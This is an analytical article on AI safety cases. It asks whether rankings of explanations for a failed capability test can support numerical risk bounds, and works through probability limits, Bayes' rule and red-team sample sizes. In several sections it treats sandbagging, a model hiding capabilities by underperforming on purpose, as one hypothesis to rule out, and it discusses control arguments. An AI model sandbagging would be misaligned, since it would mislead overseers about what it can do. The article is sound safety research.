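# Can comparative rankings of hypotheses about model capabilities justify absolute risk bounds in AI safety cases?

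## What does a safety case have to show, and what do evaluators rank?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and aircraft have written safety cases for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's first formal use to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Since 2024, researchers and AI developers have tried to apply it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Much of their evidence comes from dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network.

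When a model fails such a test, evaluators can usually name the explanation they find most likely. This gives them a comparative ranking, which orders hypotheses from more to less probable without assigning numbers. A safety case has to conclude that the risk is low enough. If that conclusion puts a probability or an expected harm below a stated value, it is an absolute risk bound. Whether the ranking can support the bound depends on what the developer has to show and what the evaluators have ranked.

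### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets them, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case applies, such as access through a company's servers for one year. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until they see a convincing argument that it is safe.

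*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual classification of the arguments and illustrates it with a robber who might steal a diamond.

- Inability: the robber is an infant. The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed.
- Control: the robber is in jail. The model might be able to do harm, but monitoring, isolation or other measures prevent it.
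- Trustworthiness: the robber does not steal. The model could do harm and reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond. AI advisers with a record at least as credible as that of human experts judge the model safe.

A model's failure on a capability test is evidence for the inability argument. Clymer and colleagues rate that argument as practical and potentially strong, but they say it scales badly because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. They also note that a developer can prove a model has a capability by demonstrating it once, but can prove the model lacks it only by ruling out every way the capability could have stayed hidden.

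### From a test score to a claim of safety

The most detailed public example is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a cyber template. It is structured as a tree, with a broad claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence supporting the lowest ones. Many of the steps also have a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the step to be valid.

The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this risk into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer monitors for them after release. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks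 to spend. The danger is that the model could help this person find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model too weak for these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

Evaluators cannot safely test a model on a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks, which are feasible exercises where success should correlate with the real capability. Here the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another exploiting them. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices would score using only internet search. They then run the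 model, with tools and some human oversight, and compare its score with the pass mark.

Suppose the model scores below the apprentice mark. The developer then reasons from that score back to the claim about risk in three steps. First, the developer infers that the model cannot do the proxy tasks, provided that the evaluators drew out the best it can do. Second, the developer infers that the model cannot lift a non-expert to apprentice level, provided that the tasks and the pass mark represent the real activity well. Third, the developer infers that conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk, provided that the chosen risk models cover what matters.

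Goemans and colleagues propose supporting most of these conditions with evidence from fine-tuning (further training on worked solutions), independent review of the transcripts, expert opinion on the tasks, and experiments with human participants. They assume two conditions without proposing evidence. The first is that the tasks and the pass mark are the only things about the proxies that need checking. The second is that ordinary under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important ways a test can understate a model's capabilities. They also treat every claim as true once the evidence is in, and leave numerical confidence to later research.

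### Four explanations of one failed test

The low score in this example is a null result, a test in which the dangerous capability did not appear. "The capability" here means the ability to raise a non-expert to apprentice level against real infrastructure. Four explanations are on the table:

- **H1, absent.** The model does not have the capability.
- **H2, not elicited.** The model has it, but the evaluators' prompts, tools or training did not bring it out. Goemans and colleagues call this prosaic under-elicitation.
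- **H3, sandbagging.** The model has it and underperformed on purpose.
- **H4, not captured.** The model has it, but the test tasks do not measure it. A model might do badly at puzzles with hidden strings and still give an amateur very good help with a badly configured industrial controller.

The last three hypotheses correspond to side-claims in the template. If H2 or H3 is true, the step from score to proxy task fails. If H4 is true, that step is sound because the model really cannot do the puzzles, but the next step fails.

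The evidence counts more strongly against some of these hypotheses than others. A lack of improvement in the model's score after fine-tuning on worked solutions is evidence against H2 and, according to Goemans and colleagues, against H3. It is only weak evidence against H4, because a model that cannot solve the puzzles will probably keep failing them after more training on puzzles, whatever it can do elsewhere. Testing H4 requires studying the tasks themselves, for example by comparing test scores with performance in realistic attacks. An evaluator may therefore have strong evidence for ranking H1 above H2 but weak evidence for ranking it above H4.

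The model has the capability under H2, H3 and H4 alike, which matters more to the safety case than how the three differ. The developer needs them together to be improbable enough, whereas a ranking compares them one at a time. Evaluators often go further than a ranking without saying so. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues judged frontier models "very unlikely" to be capable of sandbagging. That judgement assesses H3 on its own, against an implied scale of probability, and it needs more support than the claim that H3 is the least likely of the four hypotheses.

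### Three quantities that go by the name of risk bound

Writers on AI safety use "the risk is below X" to mean at least three things. The first is a rate of harm, per use or per year. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that the probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more is below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) a year. This category also includes the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed deployment period, for which Clymer and colleagues suggest 0.1% as a possible limit. The second is the probability that the model has the capability, which in the running example is the combined probability of H2, H3 and H4. The third is expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all outcomes.

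Capability tests bear most directly on the probability that the capability is present. Suppose evaluators have somehow established that this probability is 1%, and the developer is considering two deployments of the same model. The figures here are invented.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model has the capability | 1% | 1% |
| Successful attacks per year, if it does | 2 | 0.02 |
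| Damage per attack | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Average number of attacks per year | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Expected damage per year | $200,000 | $2 million |

The probability of the capability is the same in both columns, but deployment B has an attack rate a hundred times lower than A and expected damage ten times higher. A limit of 0.001 attacks a year would permit only B, while a limit of $1 million in expected damage a year would permit only A. A low attack rate also doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. A model that certainly has the capability may cause almost no harm behind strict safeguards, and control arguments are based on this possibility.

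Harm that needs the capability cannot happen without it, so if there is at most a 1% chance that the model has the capability, the chance of even one such attack is also at most 1%, over any period. That is ten times the 0.1% in Clymer and colleagues' example and a hundred thousand times the 10⁻⁷ in Buhl and colleagues'. To justify a smaller figure, the developer needs either far more certainty that the capability is absent, or separate estimates, which a capability test does not provide, of how often attackers would try, how often they would succeed and what damage they would do.

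### Do safety cases need numbers?

All this matters less in practice because hardly anyone insists on a numerical bound. Clymer and colleagues include a probability threshold in their definition of a safety case, but treat assigning probabilities to individual claims as optional. Goemans and colleagues deliberately chose a qualitative threshold because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a quantitative one for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to one would suggest a rigour that does not exist. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use broad verbal objectives or capability thresholds, and think safety cases should move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve.

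The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets signatories express risk estimates in numbers or words. The Code is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, signatories undertake to estimate "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. They may give the estimate as a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, as a cell in a matrix ("probability: unlikely" against "impact: high"), or as a single word such as "moderate".

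To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice define measurable risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They add a safety margin that must account for factors such as under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Before release, they send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents these requirements as a major advance because companies had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds, without estimating the risk itself.

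OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both the Code and California's frontier AI law, takes the verbal approach. It defines severity with numbers, and the risks it counts as systemic include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But it describes its risk tiers in words, without probabilities. For instance, a model reaches the top cyber tier if it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. Staff compare test scores with levels fixed in advance, then reach what the company calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

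Two of OpenAI's rules affect how it interprets null results. The company treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so H2 remains possible after a model fails a test. It has also at times treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because staff could not rule it out. Under that rule, OpenAI can treat a model as having crossed the threshold even when H1 ranks first.

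Older assurance practice also states its standards in words, but those standards assume some sense of how large a risk is. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard wording as "acceptably safe" for a given context of operation. British safety regulation adds the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. As Feakins and colleagues explain it, whoever owns the risk may stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This test compares effort with improvement and by itself sets no upper limit on risk. Many industries set that limit separately, and apply ALARP only between a level of risk that is unacceptable regardless of the cost of reducing it and a lower level that needs no further work. Showing that a system falls between those levels requires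 some idea of how large its risk is.

Some safety objectives are explicitly comparative. Developers of self-driving cars commonly aim to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Lee and colleagues find the same pattern, "no worse than baseline", where AI systems replace human or automated systems that were never formally certified. These objectives compare two systems, and meeting them limits the new system's risk only as far as the old system's risk is known.

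So a safety case doesn't have to contain a number under the Code or in much engineering practice. This helps the argument for rankings less than it may seem, because "unlikely", "moderate" and "acceptable" are still positions on a scale, and a hypothesis's position doesn't depend on its rivals. Two evaluators can agree that H1 is the best explanation of the failed cyber test and disagree about whether the capability is "unlikely" to be present. The developer still has to justify an absolute claim, though a vaguer one, when it uses verbal levels.

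### The objection from assurance researchers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think the AI literature has adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI developers mostly examine a finished model and call it safe because they could not find a problem. In aerospace or nuclear engineering, engineers develop the safety case alongside the design, and the system is safe because of decisions they made along the way. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are not safe to use merely because they did not fail in testing. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document confirms a decision the company has already made.

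They also find technical faults. In the cyber template, the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The gap matters because the evidence consists of monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline. These limit the damage from a new kind of attack but don't show that one is improbable. Feakins and colleagues also observe that if a deployment carries even a negligible chance of human extinction, its severity appears to be infinite, so multiplying probability by severity gives no guidance. They recommend ALARP to avoid this problem, and they accept qualitative argument as legitimate.

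Some parts of this criticism are stronger than others. Goemans and colleagues explicitly limited their template to deployment decisions, and Buhl and colleagues had already described the safety case as a document to maintain from design to retirement. But the charge about finished models fits the inability argument closely, since a null result is a failure to find a problem. Evidence from earlier in development could help with the four explanations. For example, if a developer has kept material on biological weapons out of the training data, that is a reason to expect the model to lack the capability. Sandbagging would not weaken this reason, because it does not depend on how the model behaves in a test.

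It is uncertain how much such evidence can show. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover what a model can do after training it, whereas an engineer specifies what an engine will do before building it. The cyber example is a hard case because skill at finding vulnerabilities overlaps heavily with the general programming skill that developers are trying to produce. The development record therefore gives little reason to expect the capability to be absent, and the safety case has to rely mostly on the model's failure on the test.

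## What does a ranking of hypotheses by itself say about their probabilities?

Suppose the evaluators in the cyber example rank H1 (absent) as the most probable explanation of the low score, followed by H2 (not elicited), H3 (sandbagging) and H4 (not captured). If exactly one of the four is true, this ranking alone limits what their probabilities could be.

### Limits on single hypotheses

Let the four probabilities be p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. They add up to 1, and the ranking means that p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ ≥ p₄. Two hypotheses rank above H3, and each is at least as probable as H3, so 3 × p₃ is at most 1 and p₃ is at most 1/3. By the same reasoning, the k-th hypothesis in any ranking has a probability of at most 1/k. This does not restrict the top hypothesis, but if the list is exhaustive and has n hypotheses, the top one must have a probability of at least 1/n. Otherwise all n probabilities would be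 below 1/n and would add up to less than 1.

In the example, H1 therefore lies between 1/4 and 1, H2 between 0 and 1/2, H3 between 0 and 1/3, and H4 between 0 and 1/4. The minimum for H1 holds only if the list is complete. If the true explanation might be missing, H1 can rank first with a probability close to zero.

The four probabilities cannot move through these ranges independently. If H2 has 1/2, for instance, H1 must have the other 1/2 and nothing remains for H3 and H4. Miranda and Destercke, in *Extreme Points of the Credal Sets Generated by Comparative Probabilities*, work out which combinations are possible. They show that the assignments compatible with a ranking are the weighted averages of a limited number of extreme cases. In each extreme case, some hypotheses share the probability equally and the rest have none. A complete ranking of four hypotheses has four such cases:

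| Hypotheses that share the probability | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Capability present (H2, H3 or H4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Top three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| All four | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

An assignment is extreme if it is not the average of two other compatible assignments, which is why the shares are equal. For example, giving 60% to H1 and 40% to H2 is not extreme, because it is the average of 61/39 and 59/41, which both keep H1 above H2. A 50/50 split is extreme, because any two different assignments that average to it include one that puts H2 above H1.

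Most assignments mix the four cases. If the probabilities are 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the weights on the four rows are 55%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Each weight is the gap between one probability and the next one down, multiplied by the number of hypotheses that share the probability in that row.

### The probability that the capability is present

The developer needs an upper limit on the combined probability of H2, H3 and H4. Adding their separate maximums gives 13/12, which is useless as a limit because no probability can exceed 1. The extreme cases give a tighter limit, because every compatible assignment is a weighted average of them. The combined probability of the three hypotheses is therefore the same weighted average of the figures in the last column, and it cannot exceed the largest of those figures.

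It follows that the ranking limits the probability of any set D of hypotheses. D makes up some share of the top j hypotheses for each j from 1 to n, and the largest of these shares is the highest probability D can have. For H3 and H4 together, the shares are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, so the maximum is 1/2. For H2, H3 and H4 together, it is 3/4. A developer who knows only the ranking therefore cannot rule out a 75% chance that the model has the capability, which is 750 times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues suggest as a possible limit on the probability of catastrophe.

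Requiring each hypothesis to be strictly more probable than the next barely lowers this figure, because it rules out equal probabilities but not nearly equal ones. For example, probabilities of 25.03%, 25.01%, 24.99% and 24.97% satisfy the strict order and leave a 74.97% chance that the capability is present.

The order among H2, H3 and H4 doesn't lower the limit on their total probability either. Miranda and Destercke consider the case in which an expert names only the most probable hypothesis. With four hypotheses, there are then eight extreme cases instead of four, since H1 can share the probability with any selection of its rivals. Each rival can now have a probability of up to 1/2, but the limit on the three together is still 3/4. A team that spends months establishing whether sandbagging is less probable than poor elicitation learns about those two explanations, but it can't infer anything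 about the total from the order alone.

Ruling out an explanation has a larger effect on the limit. If the evaluators could exclude sandbagging with certainty, the remaining three hypotheses would keep their order, and the limit would fall to 2/3. If they could also exclude poor elicitation, it would fall to 1/2, so the ranking would still allow an even chance that the model has the capability. Disagreement between reviewers raises the limit. If a second reviewer ranks H2 first, a limit that holds whichever reviewer is right has to be 1.

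Someone who ranks H1 first is unlikely to think the four explanations almost equally probable, so 75% may look too harsh. The developer could average over the compatible assignments instead of taking the worst one, for example by drawing random weights for the extreme cases, a sampling method that Miranda and Destercke suggest for another purpose. If all four cases get the same weight on average, the mean probability that the capability is present is 48%. That is still close to even odds, and it relies on an assumption the developer added, because the evaluators never said that the cases deserve equal weight. If the evaluators think that H1 is far ahead, they hold a stronger opinion than their ranking expresses, and they need to state it.

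### Stronger comparisons

They could say that H1 is more probable than H2, H3 and H4 together. This is the same as saying that the capability is more likely to be absent than present, and it lowers the limit from 3/4 to 1/2.

However many comparisons of this type the evaluators make, between any combinations of the four hypotheses, the upper limit on the total probability of H2, H3 and H4 will not fall below 1/2 unless the comparisons force it to zero. Suppose an assignment satisfies every comparison and gives the capability a 1% chance of being present. The comparisons will still hold if that chance rises to just under 50%, H2, H3 and H4 stay in the same proportions to one another, and H1 falls to just over 50%.

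All the comparisons still hold. Those among H2, H3 and H4 hold because the proportions are the same. If H1 is on only one side, that side was the more probable one, because H1 started with 99%, and it still is, because H1 still outweighs the other three together. If H1 is on both sides, it cancels out. So the comparisons fit a combined chance of almost 50% for H2, H3 and H4 as well as they fit 1%.

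To get below 1/2, evaluators have to say how much more probable H1 is. Suppose they judge it at least r times as probable as each of m rivals. Let q be the combined probability of the rivals. Each of them has at most p₁/r, so q is at most m × p₁/r. Since p₁ = 1 − q, this rearranges to

q ≤ m / (m + r).

With r = 1 and three rivals, the formula gives the 3/4 of the plain ranking. Larger ratios give the following limits:

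| H1 is at least this many times as probable as each of three rivals | Highest probability that the capability is present |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 100 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,997 | 0.1% |

A limit of 0.001 therefore requires a ratio of about 3,000 against each rival. High ratios against two rivals cannot make up for a low ratio against the third, because the odds that the capability is present are at most the sum of 1/r over the rivals. Suppose evaluators judge H1 to be 10,000 times as probable as poor elicitation and 10,000 times as probable as sandbagging, but only ten times as probable as H4, the explanation that the tasks miss the capability. The limit is then 9.1%, almost all of it from H4, which fine-tuning does least to test.

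"About 3,000 times as probable" is a numerical judgement, and two evaluators who rank the hypotheses identically may disagree about the ratio by a factor of a hundred. Miranda and Destercke leave even judgements such as "at least twice as probable" for later work. They warn that the extreme cases would no longer divide the probability into equal shares and that some sets of ratios fit no probability assignment.

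### How the list is divided

The limits also depend on how finely evaluators divide the possibilities. They could replace H2 with three explanations: they used the wrong prompts, they gave the model the wrong tools, or they trained it too little. H1 would then have five rivals, and if the evaluators report only that H1 ranks above each of them, the limit rises from 3/4 to 5/6. Splitting each of the original rivals into ten gives thirty rivals and a limit of 30/31, or about 97%. Merging all the rivals into the single hypothesis "present" gives a limit of 1/2. Averaging over the extreme cases doesn't remove this dependence, since the mean rises from 48% with four hypotheses to 59% with six.

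The evaluators have made different judgements in these lists, though the facts about the model are the same. "Absent is more probable than wrong prompts" is a weaker claim than "absent is more probable than any failure of elicitation". If evaluators make the stronger claim and then split H2 for convenience, that claim and the limit of 3/4 still hold. The problem arises when a safety case reports that absence was "the most likely explanation" without listing the alternatives it was compared with.

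A developer could, deliberately or by accident, make the absence of a capability rank first by splitting the alternatives into many hypotheses. Suppose H1, that the model lacks the capability, has a probability of 20%, and five rival hypotheses, which all imply that the model has it, have 16% each. H1 ranks first, but the probability that the model has the capability is 80%. Splitting can also move H1 down the ranking. If H1 has 40% and H2 has 30%, H1 ranks first. If H1 is then split into two reasons why the capability might be absent, with 20% each, H2 ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind.

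The ratio formula has the same weakness. To keep the limit at 0.001 with thirty rivals, the evaluators would have to judge H1 almost 30,000 times as probable as each of them. If a single rival covers every way in which the capability could be present, they need a ratio of 999. This comparison is the most direct one for a safety case because it compares the claim the developer wants to make with its negation.

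### Orderings that fit no probability

A ranking of single hypotheses always fits at least one assignment of probabilities, because equal probabilities satisfy it. Comparisons between combinations of hypotheses may fit none. In *A study of the set of probability measures compatible with comparative judgements*, Erreygers and Miranda give an example with three hypotheses, each judged at least as probable as the other two together. Each would need a probability of at least 1/2, so the total would be at least 3/2, which exceeds 1. A panel could make such judgements if three specialists each favoured a different hypothesis and nobody checked that their judgements were consistent.

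The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti looked for conditions that would rule such cases out. He considered complete orderings, which compare every combination of the possibilities with every other (four hypotheses have sixteen combinations, counting the empty one). Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, lists his five conditions:

- A certainty ranks above an impossibility.
- Nothing ranks below an impossibility.
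- If X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z.
- Any two combinations are comparable.
- Adding the same separate possibility to both sides of a comparison leaves the order unchanged. If H2 ranks above H4, then "H2 or H3" must rank above "H4 or H3".

Every ordering that comes from a probability meets these conditions. De Finetti conjectured in 1949 that the converse also holds, so that any finite ordering that meets them fits some probability. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted this ten years later with an ordering of the 32 combinations of five possibilities, a to e. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, sets out the four comparisons in it that cause the trouble:

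- "a or c or d" ranks above "b or e"
- "a or e" ranks above "c or d"
- "b or c" ranks above "a or d"
- "d" ranks above "a or c"

Each of the four comparisons is reasonable alone, and together they violate none of de Finetti's conditions. But if probabilities agreed with all four, we could add up the corresponding inequalities. Both sides of the sum would contain the probabilities of a, c and d twice and those of b and e once, so a quantity would have to be greater than itself.

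Snow uses bets to explain what is wrong with such an ordering. Suppose someone with this ordering chooses the higher-ranked side of each of the four comparisons and receives $1 for each chosen side that turns out to be true. The four chosen sides pay $2 in total if a, c or d is true, and $1 if b or e is true. The four rejected sides pay the same in every case. The person thinks that each choice improves their prospects, although the four choices together make no difference.

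The missing condition, which Dana Scott put into its usual form in 1964, excludes this pattern in general. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) call it finite cancellation in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*. It applies to any list of comparisons in which each possibility occurs equally often on the two sides. If the left side ranks at least as high as the right in all but one comparison, then in the remaining one the right side must rank at least as high as the left. A complete ordering that satisfies finite cancellation and de Finetti's basic conditions fits at least one probability assignment. The proof represents each combination of possibilities as a row of ones and zeros. Finding weights that reproduce the order is then a standard problem in linear algebra.

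A safety case can use this test to check whether a panel's comparisons are consistent. Erreygers and Miranda give a version that also works when the panel has compared only some of the combinations, as most panels would. If the comparisons fail the test, no assignment of probabilities satisfies them and no limit follows. If they pass, at least one assignment satisfies them, and usually a great many do.

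### Orderings that fit only one

Ibeling and colleagues write that comparisons over a finite list of hypotheses "vastly" underdetermine their probabilities. The two invented assignments below rank all sixteen combinations of the four hypotheses in the same order, because in both columns each hypothesis is more probable than all those below it combined.

| | Assignment A | Assignment B |
|---|---|---|
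| H1, absent | 53.3% | 99.9% |
| H2, not elicited | 26.7% | 0.06% |
| H3, sandbagging | 13.3% | 0.03% |
| H4, not captured | 6.7% | 0.01% |
| Capability present | 46.7% | 0.1% |

Under assignment B, a developer could claim that the capability has at most a 0.1% chance of being present. Under assignment A, that bound would be too low by a factor of more than 400. Evaluators could consistently make every possible comparison among the four hypotheses and still be unable to tell which assignment described their opinion.

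In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott asks whether two probability assignments with the same order differ in meaning, or whether the order is their only real content. He points out that many theories of rational belief and decision would need revision if the order were their only content. A risk limit would also make no sense in that case, because A and B would be the same opinion, and that opinion would be both above and below the limit.

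There are still good reasons to collect comparisons. Ibeling and colleagues report the argument that people can directly compare probabilities but not put numbers on them, and that comparisons appear to be more reliable and more stable over time than point estimates. Konek adds that when there is little evidence, a precise probability can imply information that nobody has. Both points are reasons not to demand one exact figure from evaluators. A risk bound doesn't require one, since it holds as long as every probability assignment compatible with the evaluators' opinion stays below the limit. With only a ranking, some compatible assignments go up to 75%.

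A finite ordering can determine the exact probabilities of hypotheses only if it includes exact ties. Miranda and Destercke show that a ranking of single hypotheses does this only when all of them are equally probable. Comparisons between combinations of hypotheses allow a few more cases. For example, if H2, H3 and H4 are equally probable and H1 is exactly as probable as the three together, then H1 has probability 1/2 and each of the others has 1/6. Evaluators of an AI model are unlikely to have grounds for such ties.

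In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage found a condition under which a consistent ordering determines a unique probability for every event. Whenever X ranks above Y, it must be possible to divide all the possibilities into a finite number of parts so small that adding any one of them to Y still leaves Y below X. No finite list of explanations meets this condition, because its smallest items cannot be divided further. De Finetti had earlier reached specific numbers by assuming an unlimited supply of equally probable extra events to compare with the original ones. Savage, according to Snow, suggested imaginary coin tosses for this purpose. In both cases the numerical scale comes from the added events, whose probabilities are fixed before anyone compares them with the hypotheses.

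## How much does a failed capability test lower the probability that the capability is there?

To claim that the capability has at most a 0.1% chance of being present, the developer in the cyber example needs odds of 999 to 1 that it is absent. A failed test supplies part of those odds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the size of its contribution:

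odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the model has the capability divided by the probability that it lacks it, and the prior odds are the odds before the test. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a null result if the model has the capability, divided by the probability of a null result if it doesn't. A model with the capability should fail less often, so the ratio is normally below 1 and a null result lowers the odds. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change.

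The same likelihood ratio leads to different probabilities from different starting points:

| Probability of the capability before the test | After a ratio of 0.5 | After a ratio of 0.1 | After a ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.010% |

Suppose two reviewers start with probabilities of 90% and 10% that a model has the capability, and agree that the likelihood ratio for a failed test is 0.01. After the model fails, they both think the capability is probably absent, but the first puts its probability at 8.3% and the second at 0.11%. To get down to 0.1%, the first reviewer would need a ratio of about 1/9,000 and the second a ratio of 1/111.

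The prior odds that a model has a given capability tend to rise as models improve. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers a template for inability arguments good for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger thresholds. A near miss is weaker evidence that the capability is absent than a clear failure is, and a model that nearly passes was also more likely to have the capability to begin with.

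### What a null result removes

Before the test, there is a fifth possibility besides H1 to H4, that the model has the capability and the test will reveal it. A null result eliminates this possibility and leaves the relative probabilities of the other four unchanged.

Suppose the evaluators start with 50% for H1 (absent), 45% for "present and the test will reveal it", 2% each for H2 (not elicited) and H4 (not captured), and 1% for H3 (sandbagging). Assume also that a model without the capability always fails. A null result rules out the 45% hypothesis, so H1 rises to 90.9% and the probability that the capability is present falls from 50% to 9.1%, shared among H2, H3 and H4. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 because the test had a 10% chance (5% out of 50%) of missing the capability if it was present.

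H1 ranked first among the four explanations before the test and still does. The null result could not have changed their order, because each predicts failure. The result lowered the probability that the model has the capability only because the test would probably have revealed it. If a model with the capability would have passed only half the time, the probability would have fallen from 50% to 33%.

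### Can evaluators leave out the prior odds?

Testers may prefer not to state prior odds, and likelihoodism, a school of statistics, holds that they shouldn't. It is based on the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking named in 1965 and which the statistician Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober later defended. Under this law, evidence favours one hypothesis over another if the evidence is more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that likelihoodists want researchers to publish only likelihoods that everyone can agree on, which readers can then combine with their own prior odds.

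On this view the testers would report only a ratio of 0.1. They would not estimate how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test, but whoever writes the safety case would still need that estimate. Gandenberger (2016), in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, argues that there is no good way to use likelihood comparisons to guide belief or action without prior probabilities. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, thinks this argument fails and that a broadly likelihoodist framework can guide comparative belief. Even if Tokhadze is right, this would help a developer little, because a comparative belief is a ranking, and a ranking of the four explanations leaves up to a 75% chance that the capability is present.

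Mayo's *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) raises a different problem, that someone can always construct a rival hypothesis that fits the data perfectly, and the law then favours it. For a failed test, such a rival is "the model has the capability, and something stopped it from appearing in every trial". This rival makes a null result certain, as H1 does, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1 however long the test runs. H2, H3 and H4 can all take this form. An evaluator who thinks them far-fetched is relying on prior odds or on evidence from outside the test.

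### What 520 clean prompts are worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates likelihood ratios for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs with adversarial prompts. Kaur compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that has half its harm rate (the share of prompts that produce a harmful output), because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim.

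AdvBench is a public set of 520 prompts. If an unsafe model has a harm rate of 0.001 per prompt, its chance of producing nothing harmful on the whole set is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%. For an acceptable model with a harm rate of 0.0005, the chance is 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77.1%. The likelihood ratio is 0.594/0.771, or 0.77, so an evaluator who began with even odds and saw no harmful responses would lower the probability that the model is the unsafe one from 50% to 43.5%.

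In general, for n independent prompts,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

When both rates are small, the ratio depends almost entirely on how many more harmful outputs the testers would expect from the unsafe model. In the example the difference is only 0.26, so seeing none is weak evidence that the model is safe. If both rates were ten times lower, the ratio would be 0.97. Null results are therefore least informative about rare harms, which include most catastrophic ones.

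Kaur turns the formula round to find how many prompts a clean run needs:

| What the clean run should achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
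| Give the unsafe model under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

Existing benchmarks work well for common harms. If an unsafe model would fail once in a hundred prompts, AdvBench is large enough that a run with no failures cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a tenth. But if developers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a run with no failures cannot even halve those odds when the unsafe model's failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The rates of chemical and biological harms are mostly unmeasured, but if they are this low, Kaur advises developers to look for other kinds of evidence.

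Testers can use fewer prompts if they apply a stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline outputs as harmful, because this raises the rate of outputs that count. If no output counts under the stricter rule, then none was fully harmful.

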